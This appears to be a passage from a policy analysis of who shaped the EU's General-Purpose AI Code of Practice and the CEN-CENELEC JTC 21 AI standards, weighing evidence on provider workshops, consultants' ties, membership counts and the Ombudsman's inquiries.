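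### Applying the findings to a voluntary code

The evidence on early access applies most directly to codes because their drafters also depend on companies for technical information. Klüver's finding about coalitions should apply for the same reason. Companies that supply most of the information on a technical clause will probably have an advantage even if the drafters are independent.

Citizen groups' victories in EU lawmaking are less reassuring, because they were clearest in open disputes where the Parliament had a full say, and the Parliament has no vote on the text of the Code. The Code's technical clauses are closer to the issues that drew little public attention, on which business did as well as anyone.

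The size of these effects does not carry over to AI safety codes. A company can sue over an EPA rule but can't opt out of it, so none of these studies measured the bargaining power a company has when it is free not to sign a code.

The reversion point also changes, because the AI Act still applies if there is no code. In the testing example, suppose the Commission would impose 60 hours without a code. Companies that asked for 20 hours then gain from a 50-hour code, because it is 10 hours closer to their request than 60 is. The same code left them worse off when the alternative was no rule, because 50 hours is 10 hours further from their request than zero is.

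Preference attainment can also mismeasure the success of a company that refuses to sign. Suppose a company wants 20 hours, but the code says 50. The company doesn't sign, and it persuades the Commission that 20 hours are enough to comply with the Act. Comparing its request with the code would show a defeat, although the company got what it asked for.

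## Participation records: who drafted the EU code for general-purpose AI

Thirteen unpaid outside experts wrote the Code, and none of their published biographies lists a current job at a company that the Code would regulate. But AI companies had better access to these experts than anyone else did, and studies of EU lawmaking suggest that early access increases influence. The companies may therefore have had more influence on the text than the experts' identities alone would indicate.

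The AI Office could have given other groups even less of a role in drafting the code. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that the office first leaned towards drafting it in private and opened the process after public and political pressure.

### The participants

On 30 July 2024 the European AI Office invited applications to join a "plenary" that would comment on drafts. Applicants had until 25 August, less than four weeks during the summer holidays. The Office's *Call for expression of interest* set different conditions for different groups. Providers needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Civil society groups needed a presence in the EU and evidence that they represented the people they spoke for. Academics and other independent experts needed only relevant expertise, could live anywhere, and took part as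 individuals.

The AI Office also ran a public consultation that drew 427 submissions, and the chairs based their first draft on them. Nearly 1,000 people attended when the plenary opened online on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). CSIS reports that individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of the participants, industry 21% and model providers 4%. That leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else, including civil society groups and copyright holders.

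Participants could join one or more of four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk. The work of those three became the Code's safety chapter. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, a critical account of the process, puts each group at about 300 people.

### The chairs

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from academics and independent experts who had volunteered. It named them on the day the plenary opened.

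| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical measures against systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Companies' internal risk management | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

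IEU Monitoring (2024) republished their official biographies. Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning. Schaake spent ten years in the European Parliament. Peukert is a professor of copyright law. Several people on the safety chapter had already worked on AI safety policy. Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute while advising a minister, Zacherl helped build its research team, and Privitera was lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety.

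The criteria for selecting chairs were expertise, the ability to run such a process, and independence. Chairs could have "no financial interest or other interest" that might affect their impartiality, and had to declare any direct or indirect interests. The AI Office said it might publish the declarations. The rule did not cover past employers, so Zacherl qualified despite having worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

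Critics disagreed about which way the choice of chairs tilted the process. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reported that three members of the European Parliament questioned the timing of the appointments and the chairs' international expertise. MediaLaws objected that some chairs were neither EU citizens nor attached to EU institutions. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's lobby register, complained of overly prescriptive rules from working groups "led by members of civil society", though most of the thirteen chairs worked or studied at universities.

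### Who wrote the text and who approved it

Participants could comment on the Code but not edit it. Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer predicted in a Euronews opinion piece (2024), published before the appointments, that the chairs would be the "de facto pen holders". MediaLaws confirms that the chairs and vice-chairs did all the writing, with support from the AI Office.

That support gave officials some influence. Under the call, the second working group was to base its list of systemic risks on a proposal by the AI Office. One chair had the job of merging the four groups' drafts "in close cooperation with the AI Office". Officials also picked the chairs, set the timetable and decided who could attend which meeting.

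By its own account, the Commission had less room to act after the Code was published. When a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seemed to exempt some providers from a duty to record energy use, the Commission answered that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. In *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the European Ombudsman announced an inquiry that covers this answer. If the Commission is right, anyone who wanted a particular clause changed had to persuade the chairs before they finished, which made access to them more valuable.

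### The timetable

The chairs published three drafts for comment before the final text. The dates in the table come from CSIS and the Commission. The approximate counts of feedback forms come from correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents.

| Draft | Published | Written comments due | Main feedback forms received |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
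| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 229 |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 158 |

The fall from 354 to 158 looks like the attrition of poorly funded groups that Wagner described in American rule-making. Some of the fall may have occurred because the AI Office added separate forms for individual working groups after the first draft. But the drop continued between the second and third drafts, when the forms were comparable. The number of general forms submitted fell by 31%, and the number for the risk assessment working group fell by 29%, from 150 to 107. The counts don't show whether companies or campaigners stopped writing. Some people may also have stopped because they were satisfied, although the public reaction to the third draft makes that unlikely as the main reason.

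The pace was hard on small organisations. The comment period for the second draft included Christmas and New Year, and CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* reports that this draft was twice as long as the first. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice. Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document under discussion.

The chairs were also short of time. They had three weeks between the deadline for comments on the first draft and the publication of the second. To read all 354 forms, a chair would have had to get through 17 a day, weekends included, while also rewriting the text and doing another job. They must have relied on summaries or divided up the reading.

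The AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 passed without a final text of the Code. A timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) lists an AI Board meeting, another provider workshop and a closing event between 30 June and 3 July, a week before the Commission published the Code.

### Two ways of reaching the chairs

Providers could do everything the other participants could, and they also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. According to the European Commission's advance notice, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would lead the discussion with questions, for instance about providers' consultation responses. Participants could later use what they had heard but not reveal who had said it.

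The workshops continued with each draft. Under the tentative timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers were to discuss the second draft with the chairs in the week of 20 January, after the 15 January deadline for written comments. Other participants had one more meeting, a summary plenary on 27 January, but providers had a chance to answer the written comments in a much smaller group.

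Everyone else relied on large online meetings. MediaLaws describes four ways to contribute: answering polls during a meeting, applying to be one of ten pre-selected speakers, submitting written questions, and filling in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants could vote for each other's questions, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression organisation, said there was no chat, and other participants said they could not unmute themselves, though they could send emojis.

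Ranking questions by vote favours large groups over small ones. Civil society and copyright holders made up perhaps a tenth of the plenary, so they needed votes from academics or industry to get a question into the top ten. Model providers were an even smaller group, but a provider whose question missed the top ten could ask it again at a workshop.

| | Model providers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
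| Written comments | Yes | Yes |
| Working group meetings | Yes | Yes |
| Direct discussion with the chairs | A workshop before the first draft, then more in each round | Ten speakers per working group meeting |
| Dedicated workshops | From October 2024 | One for civil society, after the third draft |

According to MediaLaws, civil society had no workshop. Van der Geest, whose organisation followed the process closely, said there was "only one at the end", where the organisers explained that only minor changes were still possible. Her account is more specific and probably correct, but a workshop that late could not have changed the code much.

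There was a legal argument for treating providers differently, because the AI Act gives other groups only a supporting role and the providers would have to carry out whatever the Code required. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. A chair deciding how long a model evaluation should take also has good reason to ask people who have run one.

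Feasibility is the subject companies know most about and have most reason to exaggerate. In November 2024, CSIS predicted that providers would use the workshops to discuss whether measures were practical, and that the "true, unfiltered interactions" would happen there. Bengio and several of the other chairs could follow a technical argument better than most officials, but they could not look up a company's internal costs, and participants who might have disputed a provider's figures were not present.

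The AI Office promised to give all plenary participants minutes of the provider workshops, but sources told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that participants did not receive them. The Commission holds five sets of workshop minutes, according to the AsktheEU correspondence, so minutes were written but reportedly not distributed to participants.

### The campaigners' investigation and the companies' complaints

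Most of the detail about how the working groups operated comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German group LobbyControl in April 2025. The two organisations interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobbying papers from companies including Google, Microsoft and Meta. They concluded that large technology companies had structural advantages and used them to weaken the Code.

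Both organisations campaign against corporate influence, and several of their sources spoke anonymously and belonged to groups that were unhappy with the drafts. The Commission and the AI Office did not reply before publication. The Commission later denied that technology companies had more access than others (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*), but that is hard to reconcile with its announcements of workshops for providers only. The claims about the structure of the process are therefore well supported, even for readers who distrust the campaigners.

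The claim that this access weakened the text is less well supported. The best evidence is that Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for one risk to become optional, and it became optional in the third draft. This shows that the companies coordinated and got the change they asked for, but the chairs may have had other reasons for making it, and the investigators could not see what was said in the workshops.

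Google thought the process was biased the other way. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". This was true by headcount, since they made up about 4% of the thousand people involved, or about 40 people. Corporate Europe Observatory replied that the complaint was supported only by a superficial reading, because the roughly 350 organisations outside the provider group had no access to the workshops. Google's point would be stronger if the plenary had voted on the text, but the chairs decided what to write, so talking to them directly mattered more than having many people in the plenary.

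Companies' other complaints were mostly about the content. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) quotes the industry association CCIA, which still saw a "disproportionate burden" in the final version. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the negotiations, told Jahangir in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (2025) that nobody was happy with the result and model providers seemed the unhappiest. This dissatisfaction is weak evidence against the idea that companies simply dictated the Code, because companies that were still deciding whether to sign had good reason to sound dissatisfied.

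Participants also disagreed about the value of openness. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some accused the organisers of favouring American companies, while others praised the inclusive design but found the speed and the technical knowledge required to be barriers. Authors' organisations were harsher, saying in CEPIC's *Not fit for purpose* that the third draft ignored their substantial feedback.

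The chairs were more positive in the introduction to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), writing that feedback had been "extremely helpful, resulting in substantial changes". Both accounts could be true if the chairs made many changes at providers' request but few at authors' request.

### The contractors

The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting. The call for a contractor described the work as logistical and administrative, "such as consolidating inputs and coordinating stakeholder engagement". Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting.

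Summarising mattered because the chairs had so little time to read. If forty organisations objected to a clause for eight different reasons and the summary said only that "some stakeholders raised concerns", a chair who read nothing else would have little reason to reconsider the clause. The investigation gives no example of a slanted summary, so this is a risk created by the arrangement, not a finding about what the contractors did.

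Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Microsoft selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can contribute to CEPS's research priorities.

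It is less clear whether these ties broke the rules. The tender said that contractors "must not be subject to conflicting interests" that might harm their work on the contract. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion, and that having such ties "does not necessarily and automatically mean they have a conflict of interest". He considered the arrangement legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. He wanted to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked.

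In June 2025, the campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who handles complaints about EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected both firms. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the campaigners said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions.

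It is unclear how the complaint ended. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing AI inquiries that Anjinho later described, and none concerns the contractors. She may have closed the case, declined to open an inquiry, or dealt with the complaint in some other way.

A decision in the campaigners' favour would have come too late to affect the Code. In an earlier case about a consultancy that advised on mergers, the Commission terminated the consultancy's contract because people might see the result as biased, and the European Ombudsman then ended her inquiry. By June 2025 the contractors had already helped with three rounds of comments on the Code, and ending their contract would not have reopened any of them.

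### Walking out

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process on 2 April 2025. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* reports that the group objected to the technology industry's "overwhelming influence" and to drafts that left the public's right to information unprotected. The group had wanted the Code to deal with deepfakes and mass disinformation.

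Other groups considered leaving but stayed. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part allowed the organisers to "rubber stamp" the process, but that even the minimum requirements might be lowered if civil society left.

Meta's chief lobbyist also said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google expressed doubts about taking part. These threats carried more weight because the Code needed signatures from companies but not from journalists. Bertuzzi said the Commission was under pressure to show that the AI Act did not obstruct innovation, and that getting AI companies to sign was the best way to do so. A civil society participant expected the drafters to give companies "enough to get them to sign". For the same reason, even an independent drafter in the signing game has to make concessions to companies that can refuse to sign.

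Reporters Without Borders could embarrass the Commission by leaving, but it gave up its chance to comment on the final text, and the chairs could finish the Code without it.

### What attendance can show about influence

Attendance records are good evidence of who had a chance to influence the code, but not of who succeeded. They show that providers spoke with the chairs before a draft existed and that civil society got its own workshop only when little could still change. Academics made up most of the plenary, but many of them may have just listened and never sent a comment.

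Some attempts to influence the Code also took place outside the plenary, so even a complete list of working-group attendees would not show them. Google and Microsoft sent papers to member states. The US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code, as Euronews (2025) reported. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* says leading American providers had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end of drafting.

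Even when a change that favours a provider comes soon after a meeting, the meeting may not have caused it. If, for example, a provider tells the chairs at a January workshop that an outside test would take six months, and the March draft drops the test, the provider may have persuaded them. But an independent laboratory may have given the same warning in its feedback form, and the chairs might then have dropped the test without the workshop. To find out, a researcher would need the workshop minutes, the feedback forms and the successive drafts to check who asked for each change and when.

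Much of this material exists. Mateus Carvalho, who is researching civil society's part in the drafting, asked the Commission for it in December 2025. The Commission first proposed limiting the request to 15 documents, out of more than a thousand that might be relevant, and later sent several batches of files. For a later code, on labelling AI-generated content, the Commission itself published working group minutes and participant lists (European Commission, *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice*). If the minutes of the provider workshops are high-level and leave out speakers' names, they would not show which company made which argument. A researcher might then have to match the topics discussed against each company's written submissions.

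## Membership counts and interviews: who writes AI standards

The thirteen people who wrote the Code did so under their own names. Hundreds of people work on the EU's AI standards, but there is no public list of their employers, and the Commission says it does not have one either.

The harmonised standards now in preparation are for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and will carry more legal weight than the Code. Harmonised standards are a long-established tool of product safety law, as Gornet and Maxwell explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), but the AI Act's requirements are unusual in also protecting fundamental rights. Standards that have traditionally covered matters such as how hot an oven door may get now also have to cover how software may treat job applicants.

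### How a standard is made

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France and DIN in Germany. A company, university or campaign group joins its national body, often for a fee, and sits on a "mirror committee" that decides the country's position on JTC 21's work. The national body also sends experts to JTC 21's five working groups, which draft the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* puts the total at more than 300 experts from over 20 countries.

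Suppose JTC 21 wants a standard on testing an AI system's accuracy. A working group calls for contributions, and a project editor turns them into a draft. The experts in the group speak for themselves rather than for their countries. They seek consensus, which in standardisation means that nobody maintains a serious objection, even if some members disagree. The convenor, who chairs the group, decides when it has reached consensus.

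The national bodies then open the draft to public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national body, which chooses whether to pass the comment on. After the working group deals with the comments, the national bodies hold a formal vote, in which larger countries' votes carry more weight. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main global standards organisations. It has similar working groups, editors and convenors, but its national members come from around the world and have one vote each.

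EU law gives four organisations a right to take part in European standardisation on behalf of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They have no vote. They can appeal against a decision, but Chiara Giovannini of the consumer organisation ANEC said in an interview for *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) that appeals take too much work to use often.

### Where company staff gain influence

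A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation based on interviews with more than ten people active in AI standardisation, quotes an expert who saw participants from seven countries make very similar points. They all turned out to have the same line manager. A convenor looking for consensus could easily have mistaken the similarity for agreement across Europe.

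Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that if he were a large company he would send his best people to Germany and France "and then echo everywhere". This plan is sensible because votes are weighted, and those two countries have some of the largest.

Companies can also supply the first draft. According to Shrishak, drafting often starts with a blank page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it as the basis for discussion. The closer the standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. Other participants can still object, but they have to argue against an existing draft.

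Small organisations struggle most with the time that standards work takes. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in JTC 21, told Galvagna that each standard takes two to ten hours a month, and the most when the group is resolving comments. At that stage, following ten standards would take about 100 hours a month. Experts who skip meetings also lose the standing they need to be heard later. *Generative AI and international standardization* says that full-time standards specialists know the procedures better and so find it easier to advance their employer's agenda. Wagner described the same attrition in American rule-making, where the burden came from documents instead of meetings.

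An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the standards. A committee could therefore have a balanced membership list and still leave the drafting to a few company employees.

Some of the investigation's other evidence is weaker. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, but a head of delegation has to present the position agreed by the national committee. Microsoft co-hosted a JTC 21 plenary in Dublin and Amazon sponsored one in Turin. This looks bad, but it doesn't show that either company changed a clause. Large companies also don't hold all the important posts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness.

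### International texts in European standards

CEN and CENELEC have agreed with ISO and IEC to prioritize international standards that meet European legal and market requirements. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO, and 81% of CENELEC's directly from IEC.

JTC 21 also had a deadline. In a 2024 presentation, CEN-CENELEC asked how to build European standards in two years instead of the usual three to five. Its first suggestion was to adopt or adapt ISO/IEC texts. That autumn, a progress chart from JTC 21's chair showed that more than a third of the standards under development were highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC ones.

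People who draft standards for SC 42 can therefore end up drafting them for the EU. When Corporate Europe Observatory looked at SC 42, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and staff from Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA were among those leading its working groups. Company representatives edited six of the seven ISO/IEC standards on the progress chart with a named editor. The sample is small, and the unnamed editors may not have been company representatives. The consumer and trade union organisations that can attend JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend ISO/IEC meetings, so they may not see a text until it is finished.

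International texts also contain more recommendations than JTC 21 can use, because only requirements can support a presumption of conformity. If a standard says that a provider "should" test for bias, a provider that runs no test still complies. An expert who sits on both committees blamed the shortage of requirements on lobbying by technology companies. That may be right, although a standard meant for countries with very different laws would probably contain many recommendations anyway.

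### Two membership counts

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who said they belonged to JTC 21 or whom others described as members. Two months later, on 14 March 2025, JTC 21's inclusiveness group sent the committee's members a questionnaire. The results, as the European Commission described them to the European Ombudsman, seem to contradict the earlier count.

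| | Count from online profiles | The committee's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| People counted | 143 | Number of replies not reported |
| Who classified them | The campaigners | The members |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% | Less than half |
| Other groups | Academia and think tanks 16%, civil society 9%, remainder 20% | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together more than half |

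The Commission has taken both positions in this disagreement. In January 2025 it told the campaigners that industry "still represents the majority of participants", but it now cites the questionnaire. The committee can't have changed that much in two months, so the difference probably comes from how each side counted.

The online search missed many people, since the Commission had put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the search missed 57 people, and the true share of companies and consultancies could be between 39% and 68%, depending on who those 57 were. With 300 members, the range would be 26% to 78%. The search may also have overstated the share of consultants, because they can win clients by advertising that they write AI standards, while civil servants gain little from it. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to expect a bias in who declares membership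 online.

The questionnaire could be skewed the other way. A trade union representative chairs the group that sent it, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer. Suppose JTC 21 had 180 members from companies and consultancies and 120 others. If 30% of the first group and 60% of the second replied, the second group would make up 57% of the replies (72 of 126) but only 40% of the committee.

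The gap could come from how consultants describe themselves, even with no sampling error. The campaigners counted 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies. A consultant answering the questionnaire might reasonably tick "independent", particularly if self-employed.

| Treatment of the 24 consultants | Companies and consultancies | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All counted with companies | 78 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
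| Seven counted as independents | 71 (49.7%) | 72 (50.3%) |
| All counted as independents | 54 (38%) | 89 (62%) |

Reclassifying seven people changes which side has the majority. Neither label is clearly wrong, because consultants don't have to disclose who is paying them. One may be working for a large AI developer, and another may want to learn about the standard and sell advice on it later. Sources told the campaigners that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office, but nobody outside the committee can check how often this happens.

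The figures for national committees are more reliable, because some national bodies publish their membership. According to the campaigners' figures, reported by Euronews, 56% of the experts in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands represented corporate interests. The UK committee had two civil society members out of 89. These figures cover only three countries, but the shares matter more than they would in a discussion group because national committees decide how their country votes.

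Not every company in the online count is a large technology company. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European firms, most of which had only one representative. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, came from American corporations, and civil society had the same number. If the largest companies dominate JTC 21, they do so through staff time, national delegations and editorships rather than headcount.

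Even if the questionnaire is accurate, civil society could also be a small minority, because the result groups it with public authorities, academics and independents. The European Commission (2025) told the campaigners in writing that fundamental rights experts take part much more than they do for other product safety laws. That is compatible with a 9% share, because very few took part before.

### Interviews with the people involved

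For *A peek into European standards making for AI*, Gornet and Herman (2024) interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts and attended the committee's meetings. The experts' experiences differed by type of organisation, but they agreed that the process was hard to understand and that too few people were available to work on AI standards. Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), includes interviews with JTC 21 experts. It reports that large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money and often become frustrated.

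Galvagna's study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, lists seven interviewees from spring 2022, including two trade unionists, a consumer advocate, and people from Huawei and the consultancy Ernst & Young. Most of the experts she could identify declined an interview. JTC 21 had barely begun its work, so much of the evidence concerns other standards.

Her interviewees said that ETUC's suggestions on a 60-page standard appeared in a single footnote, and that ANEC contributed to another standard for six years and changed one line. But David Filip of Huawei said that even industry experts are lucky if one to three lines of their work survive. A fair comparison would need each group's success rate, which none of these studies measured.

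The best example of drafters shaping a text is a European standard on lift buttons. According to Giovannini, its drafters came mainly from five dominant manufacturers and chose a colour contrast too low for people with poor sight. The Commission declined to cite the standard because it did not meet accessibility requirements. This is the account of one participant, who was on the losing side, but the Commission's refusal supports her view that the standard was inadequate.

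The interviews also suggest that companies are not solely to blame for vague standards. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements, which fits the prediction that industry influence appears in vague wording. But several of Galvagna's interviewees thought JTC 21 had no right to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. James Davenport, a computer science professor, gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. The law doesn't say whether the shortlist should have equal numbers of men and women or match the mix of applicants. He thought it unreasonable to expect a standards committee to settle a question that legislators had avoided. Saint-Aubin, the trade unionist, also did not want standards to replace law.

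Gornet similarly found that standards bodies avoid difficult value judgements by keeping their texts general, and warned that JTC 21's main standard on trustworthiness could largely repeat the law. Replacing company staff with campaigners might therefore do little to produce a numerical limit for discrimination. It could make more difference to a clause on cybersecurity or logging, where the experts accept that the decision is theirs.

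*Making digital regulation work* (2025) draws on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI. They will have to apply the standards, so they are well placed to judge whether a requirement is clear or affordable. Their accounts are less useful for establishing who controlled the drafting, unless they also sat on the committee.

### Did membership change the content?

The clearest test so far is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation should manage its AI. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to the expert who sits on both committees, large American technology companies wanted ISO/IEC 42001 to meet that requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited the text in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

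ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a hiring system wrongly rejected disabled applicants, a company managing its own risk could estimate the likely cost of lawsuits and decide that the system was still worth using. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if none of them sues.

JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system, and ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17. JTC 21's own draft on quality management went to public enquiry in October 2025.

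The companies that wanted the international standard therefore lost, even though one of them employed its editor. Other experts objected, and the Commission could refuse a citation. But the dispute, which began because a finished text already existed, delayed work on the European standard by more than a year. A line-by-line revision also keeps the original wording wherever nobody successfully argues for a change.

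The case can't show that company editors made ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. SC 42 wrote it for organisations worldwide before the AI Act was adopted, and a committee of academics might have written something equally unsuitable.

The Commission's February 2025 review of all the JTC 21 drafts is broader but harder to interpret. About a dozen officials checked whether requirements were clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices, whether others could reproduce the tests, and whether the requirements concerned the product rather than the company's competence or resources. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

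The Commission did not say who had written the faulty passages. The faults could have come from companies that wanted loose wording, experts avoiding decisions they thought belonged to legislators, or inexperienced drafters with too little time. Outsiders can't check by comparing successive drafts, as they can with the Code, because under CEN and CENELEC's rules working documents should not leave the bodies involved.

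The review shows that the Commission can find problems before a vote. Commission staff carried it out, although for earlier standards the Commission had relied on the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has people in JTC 21 and clients in the AI industry. Seven officials also follow the committee as observers. But the Commission says it cannot interfere with technical content that satisfies the law, so a draft could pass even if a stronger one was possible.

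In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave six delayed drafts to a small drafting group. Fewer authors can agree on a text faster, and the wider committee still has to deal with comments on it. But a small group makes the overall membership count even less informative. If five people write a draft and three of them work for large companies, the first version will depend little on whether companies make up 40% or 60% of the other 300 experts. Someone studying influence on those six standards would learn more from who was in the group and which passages it rewrote than from the membership count.

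### Late standards and later duties

The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. It was concerned about the delay but had no plans at that stage to write common specifications, the public substitute for a missing standard.

The legislators instead moved the deadlines. The Council gave final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The start date for duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and education moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

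Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies had slowed JTC 21 down to keep the work at ISO. The long argument over ISO/IEC 42001 is consistent with that, but it could also have been an honest disagreement about a complicated text. The timetable was also unrealistic from the start. European and international standards usually take two to five years, and closer to five in new fields such as AI, but the Commission made its first request in May 2023 and wanted the results in 2025.

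Whatever caused the delay, companies that didn't want the duties gained 16 months in one case and a year in the other. A study that compared their requests with the standards' final wording would miss this gain.

### The court rulings and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat standards as a private matter. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, which people normally have to buy.

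Corporate Europe Observatory relied on both rulings in a complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants disclose their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK that September.

In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process but argued that the 2024 ruling covers only standards cited in the Official Journal. It said that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law because they have no legal effect, and that disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The public therefore could not read the minutes while the text could still change, and might not be able to read them afterwards. There is a public enquiry, but the working group has already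 made most of its choices by then.

The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It pointed out that such a rule would exclude the AI providers whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good argument against banning people with an interest, but a weak one against naming their employers, because a Microsoft engineer could disclose their employer and keep drafting. The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

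Secrecy is less complete than the campaigners suggested. They quoted the code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation, but the fuller wording in the Commission's reply applies this ban only when someone uses information that is not in the official minutes and has no consent. Still, the platform the experts work on shows only which national body appointed each of them.

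In an April 2026 letter, European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that the court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require of the standards bodies (letter published with *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

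Her decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society participation. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later her office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

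The Ombudsman's decision concerns how the Commission supervised the process, so it doesn't settle whether companies dominate JTC 21 or whether the drafts are too weak. The decision's suggestions don't bind the Commission, and the standards bodies are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit.

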